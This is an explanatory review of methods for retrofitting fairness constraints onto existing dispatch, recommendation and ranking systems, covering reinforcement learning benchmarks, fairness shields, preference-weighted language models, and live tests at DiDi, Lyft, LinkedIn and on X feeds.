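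Chen and Xu limited the gap between the most-used and least-used households to a fraction of the gap under profit maximization. A strict limit could reduce the total energy supplied, since the company can always meet the limit by using nobody, so they added a version that lets the gap widen when necessary to keep the total unchanged. In any given round, this version earns at least as much as the strict one.

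The simulation covered 257 Norwegian households over 225 events. Moderate fairness raised long-run profit, but near-equal use reduced it and, under the strict limit, could make fairness a net loss. The Gini index of household use fell from about 0.37 to 0.25 at the fairest end of the range. When past use only weakly affected availability, even the flexible version lost money at high levels of fairness.

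The evidence for the mechanism is weaker. In the field data, households that had responded more in the past also responded more later, but keen households would produce the same pattern even if past use had no effect. Chen and Xu estimated the curve from the roughly 54 households that the model fitted best, and multiplied market prices by about 40 to make participation worthwhile for households. The model shows how fairness could offset its own losses, but learning whether it does so in ride-hailing would take an experiment on drivers.

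### What replayed taxi trips leave out

Recorded taxi trips are a reasonable way to compare two matching rules under identical conditions. In the Manhattan tests, the trade-offs were good even though NeurADP's values were out of date as soon as the bonuses changed the matching, which is a real difficulty of retrofitting.

The taxi records include only trips that took place, so they miss some of the people fairness rules are meant to help, such as those who gave up waiting in poorly served neighbourhoods. Because the simulator cannot replay these people's requests, it may understate both the initial unfairness and the efficiency lost in correcting it. Manhattan is also an unusually easy place to find the next passenger. Raman and colleagues also had to assume that demand for pooled rides resembles demand for taxis.

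Replaying requests also fixes future demand. Kumar and colleagues describe a loop in which poor service discourages requests from a district, and the lack of requests then leads to even poorer service. A replay can't show a fairness term breaking that loop, because the same passengers appear at the same times however well earlier passengers were served. It could therefore make a retrofit look worse than it would be in practice.

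High earners who lose trips under a fairer dispatcher may switch to a rival platform, which would reduce service for everyone. But a fairer dispatcher might also keep some of the low earners whom Sühr and colleagues expect to leave under the existing rules. The tests of Simple Incentives and GIFF had a fixed fleet, no rival platform and no changing prices, whereas a real platform might raise fares in a district where waits grow longer.

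The simulated drivers also did not try to exploit the rules. If priority depends on total income, someone who logs in for an hour a day will look poor all month and get first claim on good trips. If it depends on income per active hour, a driver can stay logged in while turning down short trips and collect a bonus on the long ones.

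## Reinforcement learning benchmarks for trade-offs chosen after training

GIFF and Simple Incentives add fairness to value functions trained for a single goal. Another approach leaves the trade-off open during training so that the operator can choose it later. Researchers have tested this mainly on benchmarks, which are standard tasks for comparing methods. Most of these tasks involve simulated robots that walk, swim or fly.

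How much such a method helps with a retrofit depends on what the operator already has when the new requirement arrives.

| Method | What must already exist | What the operator can then change |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioned policy | A policy trained across many weights or limits | The weights or limits |
| Successor features | Predictions of the future total of every relevant quantity | The weights on those quantities |
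| Combined specialists | A policy, a value function and stored data for each goal | The mix of goals |
| Run-time filter | A rule for single decisions, or running counts for each group | The rule or the target |

### Policies that take limits as an input

A constraint-conditioned policy takes the state and the current limit as inputs. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues similarly used multipliers as inputs, but here the operator enters the limit directly and doesn't have to find a multiplier that achieves it. The idea goes back to *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which adapted a single policy to cost limits absent from its training. Its method needed more computation than ordinary multiplier methods.

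Much of the later work is offline, meaning that the policy learns from stored data without trying anything out. Most earlier offline methods produced a policy for one preset limit, according to *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Newer ones borrow from language modelling. A network learns to predict the next action in a stored run from the recent states and actions, the reward still to come and the cost still to come. In use, the operator enters a target reward R and a cost budget C, and the system updates both after every step:

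R ← R − r and C ← C − c

Suppose a drone has a budget of 20 speeding violations and has used 15. The network then picks an action that tended to be followed by about five more violations in the stored data.

The operator can easily ask for something impossible. If the target reward is too high for the budget, the network may pursue the reward and overspend, and several budgets at once make a realistic target harder to find. Ni, You and colleagues (2026), in *CORMA*, train a separate expert network for each constraint to predict how much reward is still achievable under it. Each prediction is a bell curve with mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i, and a router network gives each expert a weight α_i. The system draws its target from a combined curve centred on

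Σ α_i·μ_i/σ_i² ÷ Σ α_i/σ_i²

If two equally weighted experts predict 80 and 60, with standard deviations of 10 and 5, the centre is 64. With the standard deviations swapped, it is 76, well above the 60 that the stricter expert predicts is achievable. The formula favours the expert with the smaller standard deviation, so the router has to learn when the stricter one matters more.

Ni and colleagues tested CORMA on ten simulated tasks, each with two or three limits covering collisions or boundaries, high speed and low speed. On average, CORMA stayed within every limit on all ten tasks. An older transformer method, adapted to handle several constraints, exceeded at least one limit on nine tasks, and a standard offline method with multipliers did so on all ten. On one drone task, the researchers also set combinations of limits that were absent from training. CORMA again stayed within all three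 limits, while the other methods exceeded them by more as the limits moved further from the trained range. These results are averages, so individual runs may still have exceeded the limits.

In these tests, only the level of a limit changes. A drone trained with limits on collisions and speed has no input for a limit on noise, and a dispatcher trained with limits on waiting times would have none for district pay. A company could train a policy with these inputs in advance if it correctly guessed what a regulator would later ask for. Evidence from real systems is also missing. *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another method that adapts to new limits without retraining, leaves real-world validation to future work.

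### Policies that take preferences as an input

Other policies take a set of preference weights as input. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, trained such policies on data from a benchmark with 1.8 million recorded runs of simulated robots. The benchmark has six tasks, five with two objectives and one with three. The tests on new preferences used a separate policy for each task.

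Each policy generates short sequences of states and actions. It starts from random noise z and moves it along a learned velocity v, which depends on the preference weights ω:

dz/dt = v(z, t | ω)

In training, the researchers blend noise z₀ with a recorded sequence x, and the network learns to predict x − z₀, the straight path from the noise to the recording. When the policy runs, it uses

(1 − g) · v(no preference) + g · v(ω)

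A value of g above 1 exaggerates the difference that the preference makes.

For these tests, Yang and colleagues removed 30% of the data, leaving gaps in the range of preferences. For each task, they trained a policy on the rest, then trained it further on the best of the remaining runs. They tested it in the gaps before any new training (a zero-shot test) and again after 1,000 gradient steps, which are small adjustments to the network's parameters. For comparison, they trained a new network from scratch for the same number of steps.

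The results use hypervolume, which measures how good a set of policies is. With two objectives, it is the area of all outcomes that at least one policy matches or beats. Two policies scoring (3, 1) and (1, 3) cover an area of 5, and adding one that scores (2, 2) raises it to 6. The units differ between tasks, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Task | New network, 1,000 steps | Existing policy, no new training | Existing policy, 1,000 steps |
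|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5.04 | 5.70 | 5.83 |
| HalfCheetah | 4.00 | 5.69 | 5.73 |
| Hopper | 0.91 | 1.95 | 1.89 |
| Walker2d | 4.80 | 4.87 | 5.05 |
| Swimmer | 2.79 | 3.03 | 3.09 |
| Hopper, three objectives | 2.13 | 3.63 | 3.66 |

Without any new training, the existing policy beat the new network on every task. The extra training steps then changed the existing policy's hypervolume by between −3% and +4%. But a network trained for only 1,000 steps is a weak baseline, so the table shows that the existing policy has a large head start but doesn't show how it compares with full retraining.

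The extra steps also used near-optimal runs from the removed regions. An operator with a new requirement would rarely have such data, because it comes from policies that already make the new trade-off well.

On Hopper, the policy did not deliver the requested trade-off reliably. Yang and colleagues score alignment from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that the achieved and requested directions are at right angles. Hopper scored 0.54 without new training and 0.60 with it, while the other tasks scored at least 0.85 in both tests. An operator could therefore request one trade-off and get a good result for a different one. Even with a perfectly aligned policy, the operator would still have to find the weights that keep pay above a given floor.

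### Successor features

Successor features can estimate how today's match will affect the constrained quantity later, which a value function trained on revenue alone does not estimate. Barreto and colleagues proposed them in 2017 to reuse learning when the reward changes.

The method requires a reward that is a weighted sum of measurable features, r = w · φ. In place of one value, the system learns the expected future total of each feature under a policy π:

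ψ(s, a) = E[φ₁ + γ·φ₂ + γ²·φ₃ + …]

Here φ₁ is the set of features after the first step, starting with action a in state s, and γ discounts later steps. The Q-value for any weights is then

Q(s, a) = w · ψ(s, a)

A new reward changes only w, so re-scoring takes a single multiplication and addition per feature.

Suppose a dispatcher predicts two totals for the rest of a driver's day, fares and pickups in an outlying district, under each of two old policies. One policy was trained for revenue and the other for coverage of the district.

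| Next trip | Old policy followed afterwards | Future fares | Future district pickups | Score at 0 per pickup | Score at 3 per pickup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the centre | Revenue | 50 | 0.5 | 50 | 51.5 |
| To the suburb | Revenue | 46 | 2.5 | 46 | 53.5 |
| To the centre | Coverage | 44 | 1 | 44 | 47 |
| To the suburb | Coverage | 38 | 7 | 38 | 59 |

Raising the weight on pickups from 0 to 3 changes the highest-scoring trip from the centre to the suburb. Generalized policy improvement chooses the action with the highest score under any of the old policies. If the predictions are exact, the resulting policy does at least as well as every old policy under the new weights.

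That guarantee covers only the weighted total, so district pickups could still fall below what the coverage policy achieved. It is also weak when the new weights are far from those used to train the old policies. If a company has only a revenue policy and now cares mostly about coverage, it is guaranteed only the revenue policy's result, which is poor under the new weights.

The variance of drivers' pay and the pay of the lowest-paid driver are not sums of features over trips, so no choice of w represents them directly. Total pay in a district is such a sum, and w can represent it if the system already predicts it. If it doesn't, engineers could fit the missing prediction from old logs without changing the existing models. This takes only a modest amount of new learning, because it estimates what an existing policy does rather than searching for a new one.

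### Combining specialists

*Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (Thakar, Dixit and Tumer, 2026) uses a similar set of predictions to build new policies from old ones. Its method, MAPEX, starts with specialist policies, each trained for one objective. It also needs their critics, which are networks that estimate Q-values, and their replay buffers, which store past states, actions and rewards.

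MAPEX looks for a large gap between neighbouring policies on the current Pareto front and sets target weights w that point to its middle. It fills a new buffer with stored actions from the specialists in proportion to those weights. Then it trains a new policy to imitate the actions that suit the target. For a stored action a, the mixed advantage is

A(s, a) = Σ_k w_k · [Q_k(s, a) − Q_k(s, π_new(s))]

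The bracketed term is critic k's score for the stored action minus its score for the new policy's action. The training loss multiplies the squared distance between the two actions by exp(A/β), up to a cap. A smaller β makes the policy more selective.

With weights of 0.6 on speed and 0.8 on energy saving, a stored action with advantages of 1 and −0.5 has a mixed advantage of 0.2, and one with advantages of 0.2 and 0.3 has a mixed advantage of 0.36. At β = 0.5, the loss weights these actions by 1.5 and 2.1 respectively, so training pushes the new policy more towards the second action, which helps with both goals.

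A critic trained on one specialist's data can be unreliable on another's. Thakar and colleagues therefore train secondary critics, so that every specialist's data has a critic for every objective. They can train these critics from stored data after the specialist is trained. On the three tasks for which they show both options, this worked about as well as training the critics alongside the specialist.

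"Post hoc" here means after a specialist policy has been trained for each objective. The experiments trained each specialist for two million simulated steps, or one million on Swimmer, and used buffers of a million steps. A company with only a revenue policy would still have to train a fairness specialist from scratch. Without a good simulator, it would have to do this by running a dispatcher that ignores revenue in a real city.

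From there, MAPEX trains each new policy as a fresh network on a buffer of 200,000 stored steps, so training needs no new practice. But MAPEX also has to test each policy to find the next gap. The settings call for five test episodes per policy, each of up to 750 steps, so testing one policy could take up to 3,750 steps. The settings also list 1,200 iterations. If each iteration produces one policy, testing could take up to 4.5 million steps in total, more than training all the specialists.

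Thakar and colleagues state in their abstract that their method needs 0.001% as many samples as established methods. The largest reduction in their results is from about 100,000 steps to 100, which is 0.1% as many. Even that figure is hard to reconcile with full test episodes.

MAPEX's fronts were of mixed quality compared with those of MOPDERL, which evolves a population of policies, and MORL/D, which splits the problem into many weighted objectives. Its hypervolume was lower than that of the better competitor on all five robot tasks, by between 18% (Ant) and 53% (Walker2d). The gaps between its policies were also wider than either competitor's on every task. Thakar and colleagues describe the fronts as comparable, which overstates MAPEX's result on Walker2d.

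MAPEX can't discover behaviour that is missing from the stored data. It also assumes that useful compromises lie between the specialists. A robot that walks for one goal and crawls for another may have no good gait in between. In dispatch, a compromise policy could similarly send drivers halfway to the suburbs and serve nobody well.

### Filters on individual decisions

A run-time filter checks each decision after the policy has made it. A shield blocks or replaces a forbidden action, while a safety layer moves a numerical action to the nearest permitted value, for example cutting a fare multiplier of 2.6 to a cap of 2. Neither needs access to the internals of the learned model. DiDi's guardrails on holding times also act after the policy has made its decision.

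Filters work well for rules such as "no new orders for a driver after twelve hours", because they can check each match separately. Fairness between groups is harder, because an unequal average results from many decisions together. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless presents a filter for group fairness, designed for decision makers already in service.

For each person, the shield receives the group, the recommended decision to accept or reject, and a cost c for reversing it. It keeps counts for two groups and must bring the gap in acceptance rates within a limit by a deadline. The expected cost from any point onwards is

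v = Σ_x P(x) · min(v after keeping the decision, c + v after reversing it)

Here x is the next combination of group, recommendation and cost. At the deadline, v is zero if the gap is within the limit and infinite if it isn't. Working backwards from there, the shield finds the lowest-cost reversals that are certain to meet the limit. It needs a forecast of future decisions, but a wrong forecast only raises the cost of the reversals.

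Like a long-run average, a running total lets a good period make up for a bad one. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that covers these shields, gives an example with acceptance rates of 0.5 for group A and 0.35 for group B over the first 1,000 decisions. One type of shield would then allow rates of 0.5 for group A and 0.72 for group B in the next period. This correction does not help the people in group B who missed out earlier.

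Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, replaced abrupt corrections with random ones that become more likely as the imbalance grows. Suppose two advertisers bid equally, but the system picks advertiser A 65% of the time. When A's running share μ is above the shield's pivot, the shield reverses a choice of A with probability ζ(μ), so A's chance of getting the next ad is

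0.65 · (1 − ζ(μ))

The share settles where this chance equals the share itself. For it to settle at 50%, ζ(0.5) must be about 0.23, so the shield reverses 23% of the system's choices of A, or 15% of all ads. In general, the long-run share of reversals in this setting is the difference between the system's natural rate and the target. The shield has to keep reversing choices for as long as the underlying system stays biased.

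If the system's natural rate changes unpredictably, the guarantee weakens. For one of the functions in the experiments, ζ(μ) = 4(μ − 0.5)², the theorem then ensures only that the share will end up between 25% and 75%, compared with a target range of 40% to 60%. The shield still helped in a simulation where the rate rose and fell around 65%.

Cano and colleagues also compared energy shields with the 2024 versions on data about income, credit and criminal risk, with 500 people in each test. The energy shields finished with an average gap of 2.6 percentage points, against 7.2 for the least intrusive older shield, but they reversed about 25 decisions instead of six. The older shield had a limit of 15 points, so its requirement was easier to meet.

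When one group is ahead, an energy shield may reverse that group's acceptances as well as the other group's rejections. Part of the equality therefore comes from levelling down, and the people who lose are those who happen to arrive while their group is ahead. The 2024 design can avoid the clearest cases by penalizing reversals of confident decisions more heavily, though its experiments used a constant penalty.

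These filters also assume that any decision can be reversed. A bank can approve a loan it had refused, but a dispatcher can't fill an unmatched ride order if no driver is free.

### Language models with adjustable goals

Developers of language models have a similar problem when users want different balances of helpfulness, caution and humour. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, combine models that developers have already trained for one goal each, starting from the same base model. The mixture gives a response y to a prompt x a probability proportional to

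π₁(y | x)^λ₁ · π₂(y | x)^λ₂ · …

where the weights λ add up to 1. Suppose a helpful model gives three possible responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05, and a cautious model gives them 0.05, 0.35 and 0.6. With equal weights, the middle response rises to about 0.5. An ordinary average would leave it at 0.35. Multiplication favours responses that both models find acceptable.

The operator can set the weights directly or run an optimization that raises the lowest-scoring goal's score as far as possible. Wang and colleagues tested this version with helpful, harmless and humorous models built on Qwen 2.5-7B, an open language model. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to measure how often each result beat the base model.

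| Method | Lowest win rate, models kept close to the base | Lowest win rate, models allowed to change more |
|---|---|---|
| MPO | 53.1% | 46.3% |
| Reward Soups, an equal combination of the three models | 50.0% | 44.8% |
| MaxMin-RLHF, new training for the worst-scoring goal | 46.1% | 44.6% |

MPO had the best minimum score in both settings, but in the second it lost to the base model on helpfulness more often than it won. Improving the worst score among the available mixtures does not ensure that every goal improves. The method also keeps several models in memory, and a new goal requires another specialist model and new weights.

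*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a single model that takes the preference vector at the start of the prompt. Training rewards the weighted total of the goals and penalizes the distance between the achieved rewards and the preference vector.

They illustrate the benefit with a simulated fisherman who can catch fish or gather wood. One conditioned policy produced mixtures close to those requested. Nine separately trained policies, each with a different fixed weight, tended to concentrate on one good, much as fixed weights failed to select plan B in the three-plan example.

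The distance penalty can cause levelling down. If the preference vector is (0.5, 0.5), rewards of 0.8 and 0.8 are further from it than rewards of 0.5 and 0.5, so the penalty alone favours the worse outcome. The weighted total counteracts this because it is higher for the better outcome. He et al. report that their language model also followed preference vectors absent from training, but those vectors still weighted goals it had been rewarded for during training.

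### Why robot results transfer weakly to markets

The robot benchmarks have two or three objectives, while a city dispatcher may have to weigh the interests of passengers and drivers in dozens of districts. Yang and colleagues point out that sampling 100 points along each of n objectives takes 100ⁿ samples. That is 10,000 samples for two objectives and 10²⁰ for ten districts. An operator could combine the districts into one fairness index, as GIFF does, which would leave two objectives. The dial would then control the index, and two settings with the same score could favour different districts.

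A company's stored data would also be less helpful than that of Yang and colleagues, who recorded runs for a wide range of preferences, including many close to the best possible trade-off. Company logs come mostly from dispatchers tuned for commercial goals and may contain few days on which outlying districts got good service. Without such days, an offline method has little to imitate.

The most complex robot in these tests has eight motors, all controlled by one policy. A dispatcher chooses among thousands of interdependent matches, and drivers can decline them, log off or switch to a rival. Recorded robot runs remain accurate after the trade-off changes because the simulated robot still responds to commands in the same way, but records of drivers' behaviour may become inaccurate if drivers react to the change.

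The robot tests also reset every few hundred steps, so a fall in one episode doesn't affect the next. A district that loses its drivers after a bad month may take much longer than that month to recover. A policy with excellent average results over separate episodes can therefore still be a poor choice for a market that can't be reset.

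## Live tests of dispatch and ranking systems

A live test replaces simulated drivers and readers with real ones, who can decline a trip or close the app. Companies usually run one as an A/B test, randomly assigning users to the old or new version of a system and comparing the two groups. This works well when the version one user gets barely affects anyone else. It can be badly misleading in a ride-hailing market, because drivers in the two groups compete for the same trips.

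Suppose an airport produces 100 long trips a day, and two equal groups of drivers normally take 50 each. The platform gives one group priority, and that group now takes 80 while the other takes 20. Judging by the difference between the groups, priority appears to quadruple a driver's airport work. If the platform then gives everyone priority, there are still only 100 trips, so each group takes 50 again.

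A test that splits users between two systems can also underestimate the new system's benefit. Azagirre and colleagues point out that if Lyft had used its new dispatcher for half its users, the better spread of drivers across the city would have helped the other half too. Comparing the two halves would have missed that part of the benefit.

### Switching a whole market back and forth

A switchback test alternates between two versions of a system across the whole market, so all drivers and passengers are under the same rules at any moment. Azagirre and colleagues illustrate Lyft's design with one-hour periods. For each pair of hours in the first week, a random draw in each region decides which version runs first, and the other runs second. In the second week, every hour gets the opposite version. Each hour of the week, such as Monday at 8 a.m., therefore runs once under each version, which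 removes most of the difference between busy and quiet hours from the comparison.

After a switch, the drivers are still wherever the previous version left them. Lyft discards the data from just before and just after each switch, but most of its measures took two to three hours to settle. The engineers therefore needed periods of more than four hours to measure the settled state. A week contains 168 one-hour periods but only 42 four-hour ones, so the test had to run much longer.

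DiDi switched between policies every three hours. If its markets settled as slowly as Lyft's, much of its data was collected while they were still adjusting to the latest switch. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of test usually underestimates long-term effects.

Switchback tests are less suited to measuring fairness than efficiency. A driver on an eight-hour shift works under both versions, so nobody can attribute that driver's weekly income to either one. The company can still compare hourly pay or waiting times by district within each period, but the effects of a fairness rule based on running totals carry over from one period to the next. Low earners who catch up while the rule is on have higher totals when it next comes on, so they get less help than they would have if it had not run before.

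Some kinds of inequality also take longer to appear than a switchback period lasts. On the Asian taxi app that Sühr and colleagues studied, income inequality grew only after about the first week. To test a rule meant to even out monthly income, a company would probably have to apply it to whole cities for a month or more and compare them with similar cities.

After fully launching its new dispatcher in one city, DiDi estimated how that city would have performed without it, using 36 nearby cities weighted to match the launch city's earlier history. Actual performance was about 5.3% better than this estimate. The performance measure was an undisclosed mix of DiDi's usual metrics. Because only one city was treated, an unrelated local change could explain part of the difference.

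### What DiDi and Lyft found

DiDi's switchback test covered five cities over two weeks. It compared a limited version of the new dispatcher with a standard dispatcher that ignored how each match affected later trips.

| City | Calls in the test (millions) | Driver income | Completion rate | Answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 4.46 | +1.98% | +0.26% | +0.09% |
| II | 6.08 | +1.26% | +0.68% | +0.53% |
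| IV | 1.04 | +0.28% | +0.45% | +0.46% |
| V | 0.47 | −0.74% | −0.82% | −0.87% |
| VI | 0.19 | +0.15% | −1.10% | −0.30% |
| Average, weighted by calls | | +1.342% | +0.422% | +0.296% |

Cities I and II supplied 86% of the calls, so they dominate the weighted average. If every city counted equally, the average gain in driver income would be about 0.6%. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suspect that looking ahead helps less in small cities, where drivers and orders are sparse. They give no margins of error for these figures, so the losses in Cities V and VI may be due to chance.

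The test also gives a rare check on a simulator. In City I, DiDi's simulator had predicted gains of 4.28% in driver income and 3.57% in the completion rate, but the live income gain was less than half the prediction and the completion gain was about a fourteenth. The researchers consider the simulator fairly realistic because the direction of the changes matched. The live version was also more limited than the simulated one, and DiDi had tuned its other business rules for the old dispatcher. Still, if a simulator can be this far off on the measures it was built to predict, its estimate of how much a fairness rule would reduce performance needs a wide margin of error.

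Lyft ran its switchback tests for weeks in most of its markets and launched the new dispatcher everywhere in 2021. The share of requests for which it could find no driver fell by 13%. Passengers cancelled 3% less often, and the share of rides with a five-star rating rose by 1%. Lyft used internal models to estimate the added revenue at more than $30 million a year. Azagirre and colleagues write that drivers had better earning opportunities, but they give no figure for driver income.

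Neither company reports how the gains were distributed among drivers. DiDi's figures are totals for each city, and Lyft's are averages and totals across the platform. Suppose 1,000 drivers earn an average of $100 a day, and a new dispatcher raises their total income by 1.342%, or $1,342 a day. 100 of them could gain $20 each while the other 900 lose about 73 cents each. Lyft's statement that drivers benefited would still be true of drivers as a group.

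### How large a 1% loss is

According to Rawat, the documented live gains of reinforcement learning over well-tuned existing systems are typically one or two percent. Lyft worked on its new dispatcher from early 2020 to late 2021. A fairness rule that reduced performance by 1% could therefore cancel most of a company's gain from a major engineering project.

Some losses that look small in simulations are large compared with the gains in live tests. Kumar and colleagues accepted a loss of up to 5% in the service rate in their Manhattan tests. DiDi's completion rate measures nearly the same thing, the share of requests that end in a served trip, and the new dispatcher raised it by 0.422%. A 5% loss would be about twelve times as large as that gain.

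The yardstick shows what a company would consider a large cost, but not what any particular fairness rule would cost. It also suggests that a good time to add a rule is alongside an upgrade. Azagirre and colleagues describe their upgrade as a rare improvement to the whole Pareto front. If an upgrade raises total driver income by 1.3% and a fairness rule launched with it reduces the total by 1%, drivers as a group still earn slightly more than before, though those who lose their best trips may not.

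### Why running totals need live data

DiDi had a controller for dropping doubtful matches but could not deploy it at large scale because the company lacked up-to-date data. The controller needed only two citywide figures. Once a minute, it would have chosen one of 41 thresholds between 0 and 0.3, based on the completion rate plus a tenth of the answer rate.

A pay floor for a district needs more detailed data of the same kind. The system would have to know how much each driver had earned there and over how many hours, then compare the average with the floor. A rule based on the gap between a driver's income and the fleet average needs every driver's total income.

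DiDi's location values use a trip's estimated probability of completion in place of its actual outcome. A fairness record can't safely do the same, because if passengers cancel on some drivers more often than the classifier predicts, the record would credit those drivers with money they never received. The dispatcher would then give them lower priority for the next trip.

Late data can also make a multiplier overshoot. In the three-plan example, the multiplier had immediate data, and the system ran the profitable plan A for three periods and then plan C for one. If the pay figures arrive two periods late, the same update rule leads to nine periods of A followed by three of C. Average pay is still 15, but drivers in the outlying district spend nine periods in a row below the pay floor instead of three.

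A driver's monthly income changes little in an hour, so updating it hourly would probably be enough for a bonus based on it. Delays matter most for requirements with short accounting periods, which also protect drivers best from long stretches of low pay.

### LinkedIn's fair re-ranking

LinkedIn Recruiter lets employers search for job candidates, and learned models rank the results by the likelihood of a successful hire. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes a full-scale deployment in which LinkedIn made these results representative by gender without changing the ranking models.

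For each search, the system counts the women and men among all candidates who match the recruiter's criteria. If women make up a share p of them, the first k results should include at least p·k women, rounded down, for every k. The same requirement applies to men, using their share. The algorithm fills the list from the top. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, the next place goes to that group's highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise, it goes to the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group below its maximum, which is the group's share times k, rounded up.

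Here is an invented search in which 40% of the matching candidates are women.

| Position | Ranked by score | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man, 0.95 | Man, 0.95 |
| 2 | Man, 0.93 | Man, 0.93 |
| 3 | Man, 0.90 | Woman, 0.85 |
| 4 | Man, 0.88 | Man, 0.90 |
| 5 | Woman, 0.85 | Woman, 0.82 |
| 6 | Woman, 0.82 | Man, 0.88 |

Both lists contain the same six people. The man who scored 0.88 loses the most, dropping from fourth place to sixth. If the recruiter reads only five profiles, they will read that of a woman who scored 0.82 instead of his.

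LinkedIn re-ranks twice, once after each of its two ranking models. The shorter list that reaches the second model is therefore already representative.

Geyik and colleagues prefer post-processing for practical reasons. One component can serve many models and keeps working when engineers replace them. Recruiter also applies business rules after the models have scored the candidates, such as removing people who already work at the recruiter's company. These rules could make a fair model's list unrepresentative, so the correction works best as the last step.

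LinkedIn's live test ran for three weeks in 2018 with hundreds of thousands of users, half of whom got the re-ranked results. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. LinkedIn also measured skew, the logarithm of the ratio of a group's share of the top 100 results to its target share. For the worse-represented gender, average skew went from −0.259 to −0.011, which corresponds to a rise from about 77% of the target share to 99%.

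The number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates answered positively each changed by less than 1%, and neither change was statistically significant. LinkedIn then extended the re-ranking to all Recruiter users worldwide.

This is the best live evidence here that a company can add a fairness constraint with little harm to its business metrics, but "within 1%" is imprecise relative to the size of DiDi's gains. Geyik and colleagues publish neither the exact changes nor their margins of error. A 0.8% loss in answered messages, which many companies would work hard to avoid, would fit their description.

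The business measures also concern recruiters, who are LinkedIn's customers. The published results don't report how many messages went to women, so they show fairer lists but not fairer contact or hiring. Randomizing by recruiter is reasonable, since recruiters interfere with each other less directly than drivers do. But the same candidates appear in both halves of the test, and a woman who hears from more recruiters in one half may answer fewer in the other.

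The target helps limit the loss in performance. If 10% of the matching candidates are women, a representative top 100 needs only about ten of them. The rule keeps the ranking from worsening an imbalance in the candidate pool but doesn't correct it. It relies on inferred gender, so inference errors affect both the target and the result.

This algorithm easily handles two or three groups if each has enough candidates. With four or more, two groups can both need the same position to meet their minimums. Another algorithm from the same work provably avoids this conflict but lowers the quality of the ranking somewhat. A dispatcher or search system with dozens of districts would need something closer to that second algorithm.

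### Re-ranking a feed from outside

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (*Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested a welfare intervention without the platform's help. They used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers during the 2024 US presidential campaign.

An earlier version of the study, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), describes how the extension intercepted each feed before the user saw it and sent it to a server. There, a language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. A post with at least four of them counted as hostile. The process added about three seconds when a user first opened the feed, with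 or without re-ranking.

The experiment ran for seven days, after three days without changes. In one part, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen treatment group, reducing exposure to them by 91% compared with the control group. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts to the treatment group's feeds, and exposure rose by 23%. The control group's feeds kept their original order in both parts.

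Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The day after the experiment, those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 points warmer than their controls (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), and those who had seen more were 2.5 points colder (0.2 to 4.8). Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to roughly three years of change in American political hostility. Reducing exposure also lowered anger by 5 points and sadness by nearly 4 in short in-feed surveys, but these effects had disappeared by the final survey.

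The effect on engagement is less certain. The 2024 version found no significant change in visits, time spent, reposts or likes, and concluded that any effect was probably small, but its figures are also consistent with a large one. In the reduced-exposure part, the treatment group liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group (16% lower in relative terms), and reposted 0.46%, compared with 0.74% (38% lower). The study was too small to distinguish these differences from chance, but a platform would care about a change a tenth as large.

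ScienceBlog reports that in the published study, people shown fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, but engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they saw. The intervention therefore probably hurt the platform's business somewhat. If advertising revenue depends on how many posts people see, the higher engagement rates would not fully make up for the lost views.

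Every participant used X on a desktop browser and had a feed with at least 5% political content. They also knew that the study would alter their feeds, but not in which direction, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. About three quarters noticed no effect on their experience, so knowing this probably had little effect on their answers.

Reordering one person's feed hardly changes anyone else's, so ordinary randomization is appropriate here. For the same reason, the experiment can't show what would happen if X adopted the rule for everyone. People who write hostile posts would then lose much of their audience and might soften their tone, rephrase their posts to get past the classifier, or leave. X's ranking models would also be trained on different behaviour.

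### Which tests companies publish

It is hard to find live company tests from 2025 and 2026 that measure how much performance a system loses when a fairness or welfare rule is added. Meta's A/B tests of its ad delivery system took place under a legal settlement and are a separate case. *FARE* (2026) comes close, with a rule that gives items of financial content target shares of exposure. However, no user saw the re-ranked lists, so its figure for lost engagement is a model's estimate.

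Companies can run such tests, since they routinely measure small commercial effects. *MetaStrategy* (2026) reports a seven-day test of a new recommendation ranker in July 2026, with millions of users in each group. Clicks rose by 2.11% and transaction value by 2.83%. *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (2026) reports a 5.3% rise in click-through rate over a month-long test. Companies could test a fairness constraint the same way, measuring pay or exposure by group as an extra outcome.

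Firms choose which tests to release, and this can distort the evidence even if every published number is correct. Suppose three companies test the same rule, which truly lowers performance by 1%, and chance gives them estimates of 0%, 1% and 2%. If only the first publishes, readers will conclude that the rule does not lower performance. Real differences in the size of the loss have a similar effect, because a company that finds a large loss will probably not launch the rule and then has little reason to write about it. The DiDi, Lyft and LinkedIn papers all describe systems that went into service.

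Selective reporting probably makes the losses from fairness constraints look smaller than they are. Fairness tests are more likely to be reported when the losses are small, and upgrades when the gains are large, so the yardstick of one or two percent is likely to be higher than the typical gain. Companies also have a reason to withhold good results. If a company shows it can equalize driver pay with almost no loss, regulators may ask why it hasn't done so everywhere.

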